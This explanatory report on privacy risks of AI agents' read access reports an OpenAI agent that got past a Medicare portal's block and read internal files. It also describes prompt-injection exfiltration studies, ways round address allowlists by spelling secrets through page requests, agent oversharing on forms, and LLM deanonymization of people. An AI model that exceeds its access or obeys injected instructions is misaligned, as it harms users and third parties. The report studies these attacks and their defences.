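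The researchers tested the instruction in each of four places: the page's title, its description, its body and the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1% (the abstract gives about 0.89). It never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check of the answer alone would have missed the leak.

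The 88.1% figure covers any contact with the attacker's server, whether or not the request contained the secret. When the instruction was to send the secret whole, the first request contained private data in 96.7% of runs. The results for secrets sent in pieces are less reliable. The paper reports private data in the first request in 26.3% of runs but within the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible under its own definition.

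The setup also strongly favoured the attacker. The model, qwen2.5:7b, is very small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The secret was already in its context, so the agent didn't have to find it, and the developer's instructions covered only how to call tools. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. But judging by the Gray Swan benchmark, the best models so far seem much less vulnerable. The 88.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a current product. The 95% may be a better guide, because a check on only the answer misses the agent's earlier requests, whichever model is running.

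The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs of each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the share of runs that contacted the attacker's site from 100% to 66.7%. Wrapping the page in tags that marked it as untrusted made no difference, although Reddy and Gujral recommend such tags against attacks like EchoLeak. Combining the two reduced the share to 56.7%. A list of allowed sites blocked every request, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's site that no sensible list would include.

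There were also no leaks when a filter checked addresses for random-looking text, but it's unclear whether the filter prevented them, because the agent attempted no requests while it was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when monitored. But such a filter inspects a request only after the model has produced it, so the model had no obvious way to detect the filter. Something else may have differed between the runs.

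### Which addresses may the agent open?

Products therefore need a control on the requests themselves, but attackers can get around the obvious one, a list of trusted sites. OpenAI explains that many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. Attackers can also use a trusted site directly. Willison gives the example of a list that allows every site under azure.net, where an attacker could set up their own server.

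A list can fail even when it contains only the developer's own service. PromptArmor found an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent whose list included Anthropic's API (Willison, 2026). The injected instructions supplied the attacker's key to that API, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. A strictly read-only agent couldn't have uploaded the files, but the list would still have allowed the request.

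An agent can leak data even if it can open only the exact addresses it is given, which is a stricter limit than checking the site. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI imposed this limit on ChatGPT after ShadowLeak by stopping it from altering addresses. Radware got around the limit by preparing a separate page for each letter and digit. The injected instructions told ChatGPT to open the pages that spelled out the secret, and Radware read the secret from the order of the requests. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report from January 2026, says that the fix restricted links from emails, with an exception for addresses in a well-known public index.

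Later that month OpenAI set out a more general rule. ChatGPT loads a web address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already seen that exact address. The crawler records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations. If it hasn't seen the address, ChatGPT shows the user a warning or has the agent try another site. An address containing Ines's bank code would fail the check because nobody has published that address. The rule spares OpenAI from having to decide which sites are honest.

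Radware's method can still work under this rule if the crawler has indexed the attacker's pages. Embrace The Red says that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. The blog also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

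Anthropic lets the ordinary Claude chat assistant open only web addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, until Ayush Paul reported in 2026 that this exception let data out. Willison (2026) describes how Paul built a site that told Claude to identify its user by following links letter by letter. Each page had one link per letter, and Claude used them to spell out the user's name, home city and employer, which it had from its memory of earlier chats. The site served this version only to Claude, so a person inspecting it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

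Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the exception. Removing it makes Claude somewhat less useful as a researcher. If the letting agent's page links to a table of local rents, Claude can't open the table unless its search tool also returns the table's address or the user types it in. Some risk remains, because an attacker who got enough pages into the search results could still have Claude choose among them. That would be much harder than putting links on a page.

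### How much can a choice of pages reveal?

An agent that can choose which live pages to open can pass on information through its choices. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program can't send messages or save files, it could encode the data in the bill it produces, or vary how heavily it uses the computer while its owner watches the load. Lampson called a route like the second, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

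If an agent can open any one of N pages, and the attacker can see which one it opened, each request carries up to log₂ N bits. With 64 pages, that is 6 bits. Ines's bank code has a million possible values, which is about 19.9 bits. Three requests carry at most 18 bits, so the agent needs four requests to permitted pages, which can carry 24 bits, to reveal the code.

| Pages to choose from | Bits per request | Requests needed for a six-digit code |
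|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 64 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2 |

Each page of Paul's site had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, and the blogger dyb estimates that about 30 requests would have been enough to send the name, employer and home town. That is the best case for an attacker, because it assumes the model makes no mistakes when it converts the secret into page choices. Longer sequences give the model more chances to fail. In *Silent Egress*, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of runs when it had to send the secret whole, and in 77% when it had to send it in four pieces.

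Lampson noted that a customer who can accept some leakage may find it more practical to limit a covert channel's capacity than to close it. Embrace The Red suggests two ways to do this for web pages. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and use it for repeat visits, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker sees at most one request for each page during that time. If the attacker has only ten pages, one for each digit, the agent can then no longer leak a code with a repeated digit just by opening the matching pages in order.

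It makes much less difference with 64 pages. There are still 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ≈ 15.2 million sequences of four different pages, far more than the attacker needs. If the requests also arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which four pages the agent opened. There are 635,376 possible sets, which is too few, so the attacker would need a fifth request.

The software could also limit the number of requests to each site. Suppose it allows three. With 64 pages, the agent could still produce 266,305 different sequences of up to three requests. That would narrow the million possible codes to about four, and most login pages allow more than one guess. Such a limit protects long documents much better. Spelling out a 30,000-character lease one letter at a time would take 30,000 requests, so even a limit of 100 would protect nearly all of it, unless the attacker had hundreds of sites.

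### Reading from stored copies

If the agent reads only copies of pages that the provider saved earlier, an attacker can't see which ones it opens, no matter how many of them are the attacker's own. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, in which ChatGPT browses only cached content and no live requests leave OpenAI's network.

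The provider has to save the pages before the agent asks for them. If the software fetched a missing page on demand and then stored it, the first request for each page would still reach the site. Ordinary caching therefore only reduces how much data can leak through page requests. Giving the agent only pages that were already saved removes this channel.

Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files or showing web images in ordinary answers, and can leave search results outdated or missing, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. The restriction on images matters because an image could leak data even if browsing were safe. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, but it is becoming widely available, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data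 Exfiltration Risks* reports that the rollout includes free personal accounts.

Ines could use such a mode to compare her lease with local rents, since last month's rents would probably be good enough. It would be less useful for checking whether a shop was still available that morning. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and affect an answer's accuracy. If they made the assistant include the most Ines could afford in a draft reply to the letting agent, and she sent it without reading it closely, the letting agent would have the figure even though the assistant had made no live requests.

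## What does broad read access expose when nobody is attacking?

An assistant can expose private information even when everyone involved is honest, if it takes something a person shared in one setting and uses it in another.

Suppose an employee emails Ines about a back operation to explain why he needs three weeks off. Months later, Ines asks her assistant which of her staff should manage a second shop. The assistant searches her mail, finds the message and gives the operation as a reason to choose someone else. The employee would have good reason to object, even though Ines already had the email and no outsider has learned anything. He told her about the operation so that she could arrange cover.

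The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains his objection. She argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that passing it on or using it against those norms violates privacy. The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it. In the employee's case, only the terms have changed. File permissions don't reflect that change, because they record who may open an item but not for what purpose.

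An assistant with a wider read scope (the set of files, accounts and sites it can read) can mix information from more settings. A human assistant with the same access might also have read the email, but would probably have known not to mention it.

### Files that were open but hard to find

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only material they have permission to view. But many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, as John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. Someone once shared a site with the whole company, created a public link, or added people to a group that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot.

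The joke in the title is a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no count, so his statement is evidence that this happens but doesn't show how often.

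According to Bargury, companies relied on files being tedious to find. An employee could have found the salary file by opening folders for days, but few people would bother, whereas an agent doesn't get tired. Speed is probably only part of the change, since office software had keyword search long before Copilot. But a keyword search finds a restructuring plan only if somebody thinks to look for one, whereas the employee in the sketch asked about her goals and the assistant chose what to search for.

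### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A company can label an email or document as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026 the policy failed for some emails. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, so the fault lasted at least 20 days for some customers. It is unclear when it began.

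Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). England's National Health Service, whose IT dashboard carried a notice about the fault, said that only the people who wrote the emails could see what Copilot had processed. If so, the direct harm was small, because Copilot was summarising people's own messages back to them.

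But Microsoft also said that Copilot should leave out protected content even when the user has permission to view it. That rule makes sense because a summary can spread further than the original. If a manager asks Copilot for a project update and it draws on a confidential email, the manager may send the update to people who should not see that email. A sent message may also quote the message it answers, so TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could read whole threads, including what other people had written.

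After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the policy with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The policy worked, but the reply still confirmed that a confidential email about the project existed.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Copilot stayed within its users' permissions, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its own while researching public spending on medicine. Nobody had asked it to break into anything. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance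 system. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. An OpenAI spokesperson said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

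The test file shows that the agent was not read-only, even though its task was only to find information. The disclosure took much longer than the breach.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
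| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| Late September | The prime minister announces it |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff recorded it. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

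OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. In September, Marles had described the agent's contacts with three other sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, as "entirely normal". OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. He also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents, which the government is considering. The inquiry has so far revealed more about the delay than about the breach, and the public account of what the agent read still comes largely from OpenAI's own review.

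### GapLeak: one missing field

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary reason agents read too much. Suppose a user asks an agent to return a purchase and gives it the item, the date and the reason. The shop's form also has a field for an order number, which the user hasn't supplied but which is somewhere in the user's account. A person might leave the field blank, but the agent often searches the account for the number.

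The study separates the sources a task authorises, L, from more sensitive sources the agent can reach, H. An information gap is a requested field that the agent can find in H but not in L. The leak then has three stages:

1. The agent searches H for the missing field.
2. Whatever else it reads there, such as billing details or relatives' names, stays in its context.
3. The form has optional boxes with friendly guidance, for example that a backup contact may help with follow-up, and the agent fills them with what it has collected.

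In the third stage, a website operator acts as a mild adversary by wording the guidance to attract extra information. The form contains no hidden text and no instruction to abandon the user's task, so filters for injected instructions would have little to detect.

The researchers built mock websites for a job application, a shop return, a travel booking and a medical intake form, with invented personal data. They tested three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The six main models were GPT-5.4 and its Mini version, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 640 runs per condition.

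The headline result is an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%. This is a score, not the share of runs that leaked. For each completed task, the researchers took the fraction of sensitive categories that the agent disclosed, B, and the same fraction weighted by sensitivity, V, and averaged them:

OD = (B + V) / 2

The shop return has five categories, with weights that add up to 16. An agent that disclosed only billing information, which has a weight of 5, would have B = 1/5 and V = 5/16, for a score of about 26%. The average score for the user's own information was 36.2%. Agents also disclosed 38.6% of the tracked details about other people, and the 37% figure combines the two.

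The study's completion figures give a better idea of how often something leaked. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Website | Material the agent started from | Completed | Completed with no unnecessary disclosure | Completed tasks that disclosed something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All the user's files | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Manipulated | A complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
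| Manipulated | A summary with one field missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |

The first row is the most relevant to honest use, because nobody had reworded the form to elicit information. Agents still disclosed something unnecessary in about half of the completed tasks. However, the definition is strict, since filling in any optional field counts as unauthorised. On the medical form, nearly every agent gave a family contact, as many patients would.

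When Cheong and colleagues gave BrowserUse agents the ordinary website and a complete summary, the agents completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing unnecessary. They could still have opened the sensitive files, but they didn't need to. The paper reports no test of an ordinary form with one field missing, which is probably the most common case. It therefore shows that gaps make a manipulative form more effective, but not how much an agent would disclose to an ordinary form.

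The paper calls the gap the primary driver of disclosure, but this fits the shop return and the medical form better than the other two tasks. In the job application, three of the models made up the missing email address in every run instead of searching for it. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. The more capable models were not safer either. When the agents had all the user's files and a manipulated return form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% for disclosure, while Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing in the returns it completed. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

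A read-only agent can't submit a form, so it could not complete the third stage by itself, but the first two stages require only reading. On three of the four tasks, agents using DoBrowser opened between 75% and 84% of the sensitive sources on average. A read-only assistant that did the same would have that material in its context when it wrote an answer or a draft for the user to send.

The related benchmark AgentDAM tests whether agents use sensitive information only when a task needs it, and SPILLage tests for oversharing on unmodified websites with no adversary. Cheong and colleagues describe SPILLage as closer to everyday use and GapLeak as better at showing where the excess information came from.

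The researchers also told the agents which sources and fields to use. On the medical form, strict instructions reduced disclosure to zero, but the agents still opened sensitive files and completed fewer tasks. The paper's introduction says that, across the whole study, disclosure persisted in 77% of tasks completed under strict instructions. The rates in its results, 29.8% for completion and 23.3% for completion without disclosure, imply about 22% instead, if both cover the same runs.

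A check just before submission worked better. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared each optional field with the summary and deleted anything the summary didn't support. The disclosure score for the user's own information fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. The remaining leaks were in required fields, which the check didn't change. The check also didn't limit what the agents read before submission.

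### How long do the copies last?

When Ines's assistant opens the email about the operation, the text enters its context. The product may then save the text with the conversation, and the provider may keep its own logs. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Privacy* that chat histories come to hold a great deal of information about people's habits, preferences and secrets. Some assistants also have a memory feature that carries facts from one conversation into later ones. The name, city and employer that Ayush Paul's website extracted came from Claude's memory of earlier chats.

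Deleting the original email doesn't delete these copies. How long they last depends on the provider, the account type and settings, so Ines would have to ask separately about chats, logs and memory.

OpenAI's investigation gives some idea of how long a provider can keep records of its own agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025. Some of the records were therefore at least ten months old. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data. The records come from training and testing, so they don't show how long OpenAI keeps a customer's conversations.

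Keeping records can help uncover past breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old runs, and the breach would probably have remained unknown if OpenAI had deleted them after a month. A provider can get some of that benefit with less exposure by deleting file contents earlier than the list of which files an agent opened.

### Does it matter if the user could already see it?

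Microsoft said of the Copilot fault that users saw nothing they weren't authorised to see. People usually defend giving an assistant all of its user's read access the same way, and the argument has some force. If an employee can open the salary file, the company already has a problem, and removing the assistant would only hide it. If the assistant finds the file, someone may even correct the permissions.

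But the reply treats permission to open a file as permission to use it for anything. GapLeak distinguishes what the agent can reach through the user's account from what it should use for the task. Ines may read every email her employee sends her, but he can still object to how her assistant uses one. The reply also holds only if the agent respects the limits of its access, which the agent in the Medicare case did not.

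Companies can narrow the read scope in several ways.

| Change | What it keeps from the assistant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Review old links and groups | Files the user should never have been able to open | Takes staff time, and permissions drift again |
| Hide whole sites from Copilot | Everything on those sites | Copilot can't answer questions that need them |
| Exclude labelled items | Emails and documents marked confidential | Misses unlabelled items and depends on the software working |
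| Exclude outside email | Messages from external or untrusted senders | Would exclude the landlord's letter |
| Give access by task | Everything outside the chosen files | Someone has to choose the files |

Microsoft's tool for hiding sites, Restricted Content Discovery, comes with Copilot licences, and Office365ITPros recommends that every organisation with Copilot use it. A newer control for outside email is off by default, according to *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026). This control probably protects more against injected instructions than against oversharing, since a company's most sensitive files are usually its own.

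Granting access by task comes closest to contextual integrity, because it ties what the agent can read to the reason for reading it. Cheong and colleagues argue that least privilege is not sufficient to prevent leaks like those in their study, but they tested it as an instruction and left the sensitive files within the agent's reach. If the agent's credential had covered only the files for the task, the agent could not have searched the others for the missing field. It would have had to ask the user, leave the field blank or make something up.

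Ines could keep staff appraisals and absence emails in separate folders, and let the assistant open only the appraisals when she asks about a promotion. She would have to set this up in advance, and an appraisal might still mention the operation. But the assistant could no longer come across the employee's email while looking for something else.

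## What can an agent learn by combining open sources?

Ines can keep an employee's email about his back operation away from her assistant by moving it to another folder. She has no such control over the public web, where the assistant can read what people have posted about themselves and each other.

Suppose Ines asks her assistant who wrote a harsh review of her shop under a made-up username. The assistant finds the same username on a parents' forum, where the user mentions having twins and working nights as a nurse. A hospital newsletter shows a night nurse who cycles to work, and a local paper once ran a story about her twins. The assistant combines these details and gives Ines the nurse's name. It has only read public pages, but the reviewer is no longer anonymous.

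Items that each reveal little can reveal more when combined, which is called the mosaic effect. An assistant that can also read private files has more items to combine, but public ones alone can be enough.

### From secrecy law to location tracking

The mosaic theory comes from intelligence gathering. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traces its history in disputes over the US law that lets people request government records. Since the 1970s, government agencies have used the theory to withhold records that look harmless, arguing that an adversary could combine them with others. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that the theory describes something real, but points out that people usually use it as an argument for withholding records. That argument could justify withholding almost any record, since almost any record could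 matter to someone who has the rest.

The theory later supported limits on police surveillance. In 1983 the US Supreme Court allowed police to use a radio beeper to follow a car on a single trip without a warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it ruled that police need a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to a car and monitor its movements. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. But separate opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of a mosaic approach, according to Just Security. This approach considers how long the monitoring lasted and how much it revealed. Hardly anyone who sees a car make one trip on a public street also sees where it goes every day for a month.

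### How few clues identify one person?

The best-known figures come from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who used the 1990 US census. According to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, she found that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was probably unique for 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county. Golle repeated the postcode calculation on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

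To name someone whose combination of details is unique, an investigator also needs a list that connects those details to names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a test of this on volunteers in a genetics project. Sweeney used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 (42%) of the 579 volunteers who had given all three details. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

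Much weaker clues also work if there are several. Suppose the reviewer lives in a city of one million people. The percentages below are invented.

| Clue | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Works as a nurse | 1% | 10,000 |
| Works nights | 5% | 500 |
| Has twins | 2% | 10 |
| Cycles to work | 20% | 2 |

The general formula, for a population N and clues that each keep a fraction f of it, is:

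n = N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

This assumes that the clues are independent, so that nurses are no more likely than anyone else to work nights. But many nurses work nights. If 40% of them do, the second clue leaves 4,000 people instead of 500, and all four leave 16 instead of 2. The estimate can also be too high. If parents of twins rarely cycle to work, the reviewer may be the only person who fits.

John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* does the same sum for Sweeney's three details and gets 29.7 bits. Singling out one American takes fewer than 29, so in theory the three details could identify everybody. The census counts were lower, at 87% and 63%, so such a sum can be far from the truth. Cook notes that he assumed independence several times.

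The clues also have to be true. If each of the four has a 90% chance of being true, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that they all are. About a third of the time, Ines's assistant would rule out the real reviewer and might name a stranger who happened to fit.

### Can language models do the matching?

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) did the first comprehensive study of whether language models can infer personal traits from what people write. They concluded that models could do this at a previously impossible scale, and that removing identifying details from the text was not an effective defence. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", mentions a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a model can infer that the blogger is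 a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne, though she has stated none of this.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could go beyond details such as age and city and find a person's name. Their subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and handles. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest.

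The researchers also built a pipeline that searches a fixed set of candidates. One model extracts details from each person's posts, software finds the most similar candidates, and other models pick the best match and rate the confidence of that match. In the results below, recall is the share of people the system matched correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that were right.

| Task | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
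|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | Anyone | 67% | 90% |
| Name a scientist from a redacted interview by searching the web | Anyone | 27% (9 of 33) | 82% |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

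On the LinkedIn task, an older method that didn't use language models reached a recall of 0.1% at the same precision. The film result is low because about half the users mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. People therefore become easier to identify as they post more, even about trivial topics like films.

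The researchers acknowledge that 67% is probably too high for people trying to stay anonymous, because everyone in that test had chosen to link the account to a real name. The interviews give a better estimate. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the same public collection, which Anthropic had redacted before release, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure could be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic can check every identity.

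### What happens when most people can't be found?

In the pipeline tests, everyone had a match among the candidates. Many real accounts have none, and any name the system gives for one of those is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision like this:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of the accounts with a match, T is the share that the system matches correctly and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match for which the system still gives a name.

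Suppose T is 50%, M is zero and F is 1%. Precision is 98% if half the accounts have a match, but only 34% if one in a hundred does, which means about two out of three names are wrong.

An attacker can reduce this problem by keeping only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues report that recall stays at 9% or more, with 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. But their test was too small to establish that precision, which requires the system to name a match for only about one in a million of the accounts that have none. The researchers tested 5,000 such accounts, so they must have seen no false alarms. They could also have seen none if the true rate were 0.06%, and precision would then be below 2%.

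### Newer models, with and without search

Wen and Li tested more recent models on people whose identities they knew. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to their own web pages. A model used those pages to write a realistic interview with each person, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. The agents could make up to ten web searches per interview, but their software hid results from the forum.

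The five best of 15 model configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. The people had a public presence, which made the task easier. With search turned off, three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still named 15% to 28% of them, because the models had learned about these people in training. Taking away an agent's reading tools therefore reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

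Models can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of ten-row tables, one with identities and one without, with exactly one person appearing in both. In one version of the task, the user asked only an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these cases and GPT-5 in 13%. The match was easy to find in such small tables, but the gap between the models suggests that developers have some control over this behaviour.

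### Couldn't a skilled investigator always do this?

Lermen and colleagues say their system uses the same clues a good investigator would notice. They argue that "practical obscurity" protected most people, meaning that piecing together information about an ordinary person took too much work to be worth doing. Their web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

Chen and colleagues directly compared an agent with human experts. They built a system called IcebergExplorer and started it with only the names and employers of 30 computer scientists, all of whom had consented.

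| | Facts found per person | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |

The agent saves little time on one target, and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the time saved becomes important with many targets. At 18 minutes each, profiling 1,000 people would take an expert about 300 hours. Someone with no training could run the agent on all of them at once, for under $3 a person by the researchers' estimate. Unlike the experts, the agent made mistakes, so 1,000 of its profiles would contain several thousand false statements.

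Skill was also probably never the main barrier. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people in mainland China about doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details without consent. Most of the incidents began with arguments online. Specialists were responsible less often than ordinary users, who included strangers from comment sections, classmates and former partners. The doxxers searched by hand, compared profiles across platforms, collected screenshots and sometimes bought data. An angry person will spend an evening on this. An agent can do the work, so someone who is only mildly annoyed, as Ines is with her reviewer, can do it too.

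### Photographs and phishing

Photographs add clues their owners may not notice. IcebergExplorer transcribes background text in a picture and looks for signs of where it was taken. Of 49 images it collected in one set of tests, 7 still had hidden data from the camera, sometimes including the location. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.3% of the photographs it found were genuine and showed the right person, compared with 40% of those the human experts found.

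In a second study, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92.3% of the facts. One of them had posted restaurant reviews and location tags from cafés. The weekday tags clustered around an office in one city and the weekend tags in another. Although no single post contained this information, the agent worked out from the tags that the person commuted weekly and where the family home was, and it estimated the person's wealth from the price of the meals.

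Criminals can use such profiles for spear phishing, which is fraud using messages written for a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI tool researched each participant online and wrote them an email. The research was accurate and comprehensive for 88% of the targets. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the research rather than the writing.

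The contact details are also easy to collect. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a group of agents that gathered email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. An agent needs no write access for any of this, since the criminal can send the emails with other software.

### How often do agents refuse?

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often each system declined to profile the 30 scientists.

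| How the researchers used the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro refused | GPT-4o refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 70% | 10% |
| With web search and reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| In the provider's Deep Research product | 100% | Not tested |
| Inside IcebergExplorer | 3.3% | 30% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in one product and almost none in another setting. The other four Deep Research products tested, from Doubao, Qwen, Meta and Perplexity, never refused. Models without search refused the most, though they could also provide the least information.

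These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a request for a scientist's public record looks more legitimate than one about a private person, so the refusal rate for someone like Ines's reviewer may be higher. Newer results are mixed. The best configurations in *AgentDoxx* named almost half the people when told to, so they can't have refused much more than half the time. But *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that search with images, reports that GPT-5 declined to identify people in photographs, even public figures, and so scored below much smaller models on some tests.

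### Why permission checks miss it, and what might catch it

A permission check determines whether an agent may open a particular page, so every public page passes. The harm comes from combining information across pages, which no single check examines.

Limiting what an agent may look for in each task would prevent some cases. An assistant comparing rents has no reason to research a named person, so its software could block such searches. The limit has to be in the software because agents don't keep to the task on their own. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested collected data outside their task, and that those which completed more tasks generally collected more of it. Capping the number of searches would help much less, since ten were enough for the agents in *AgentDoxx*.

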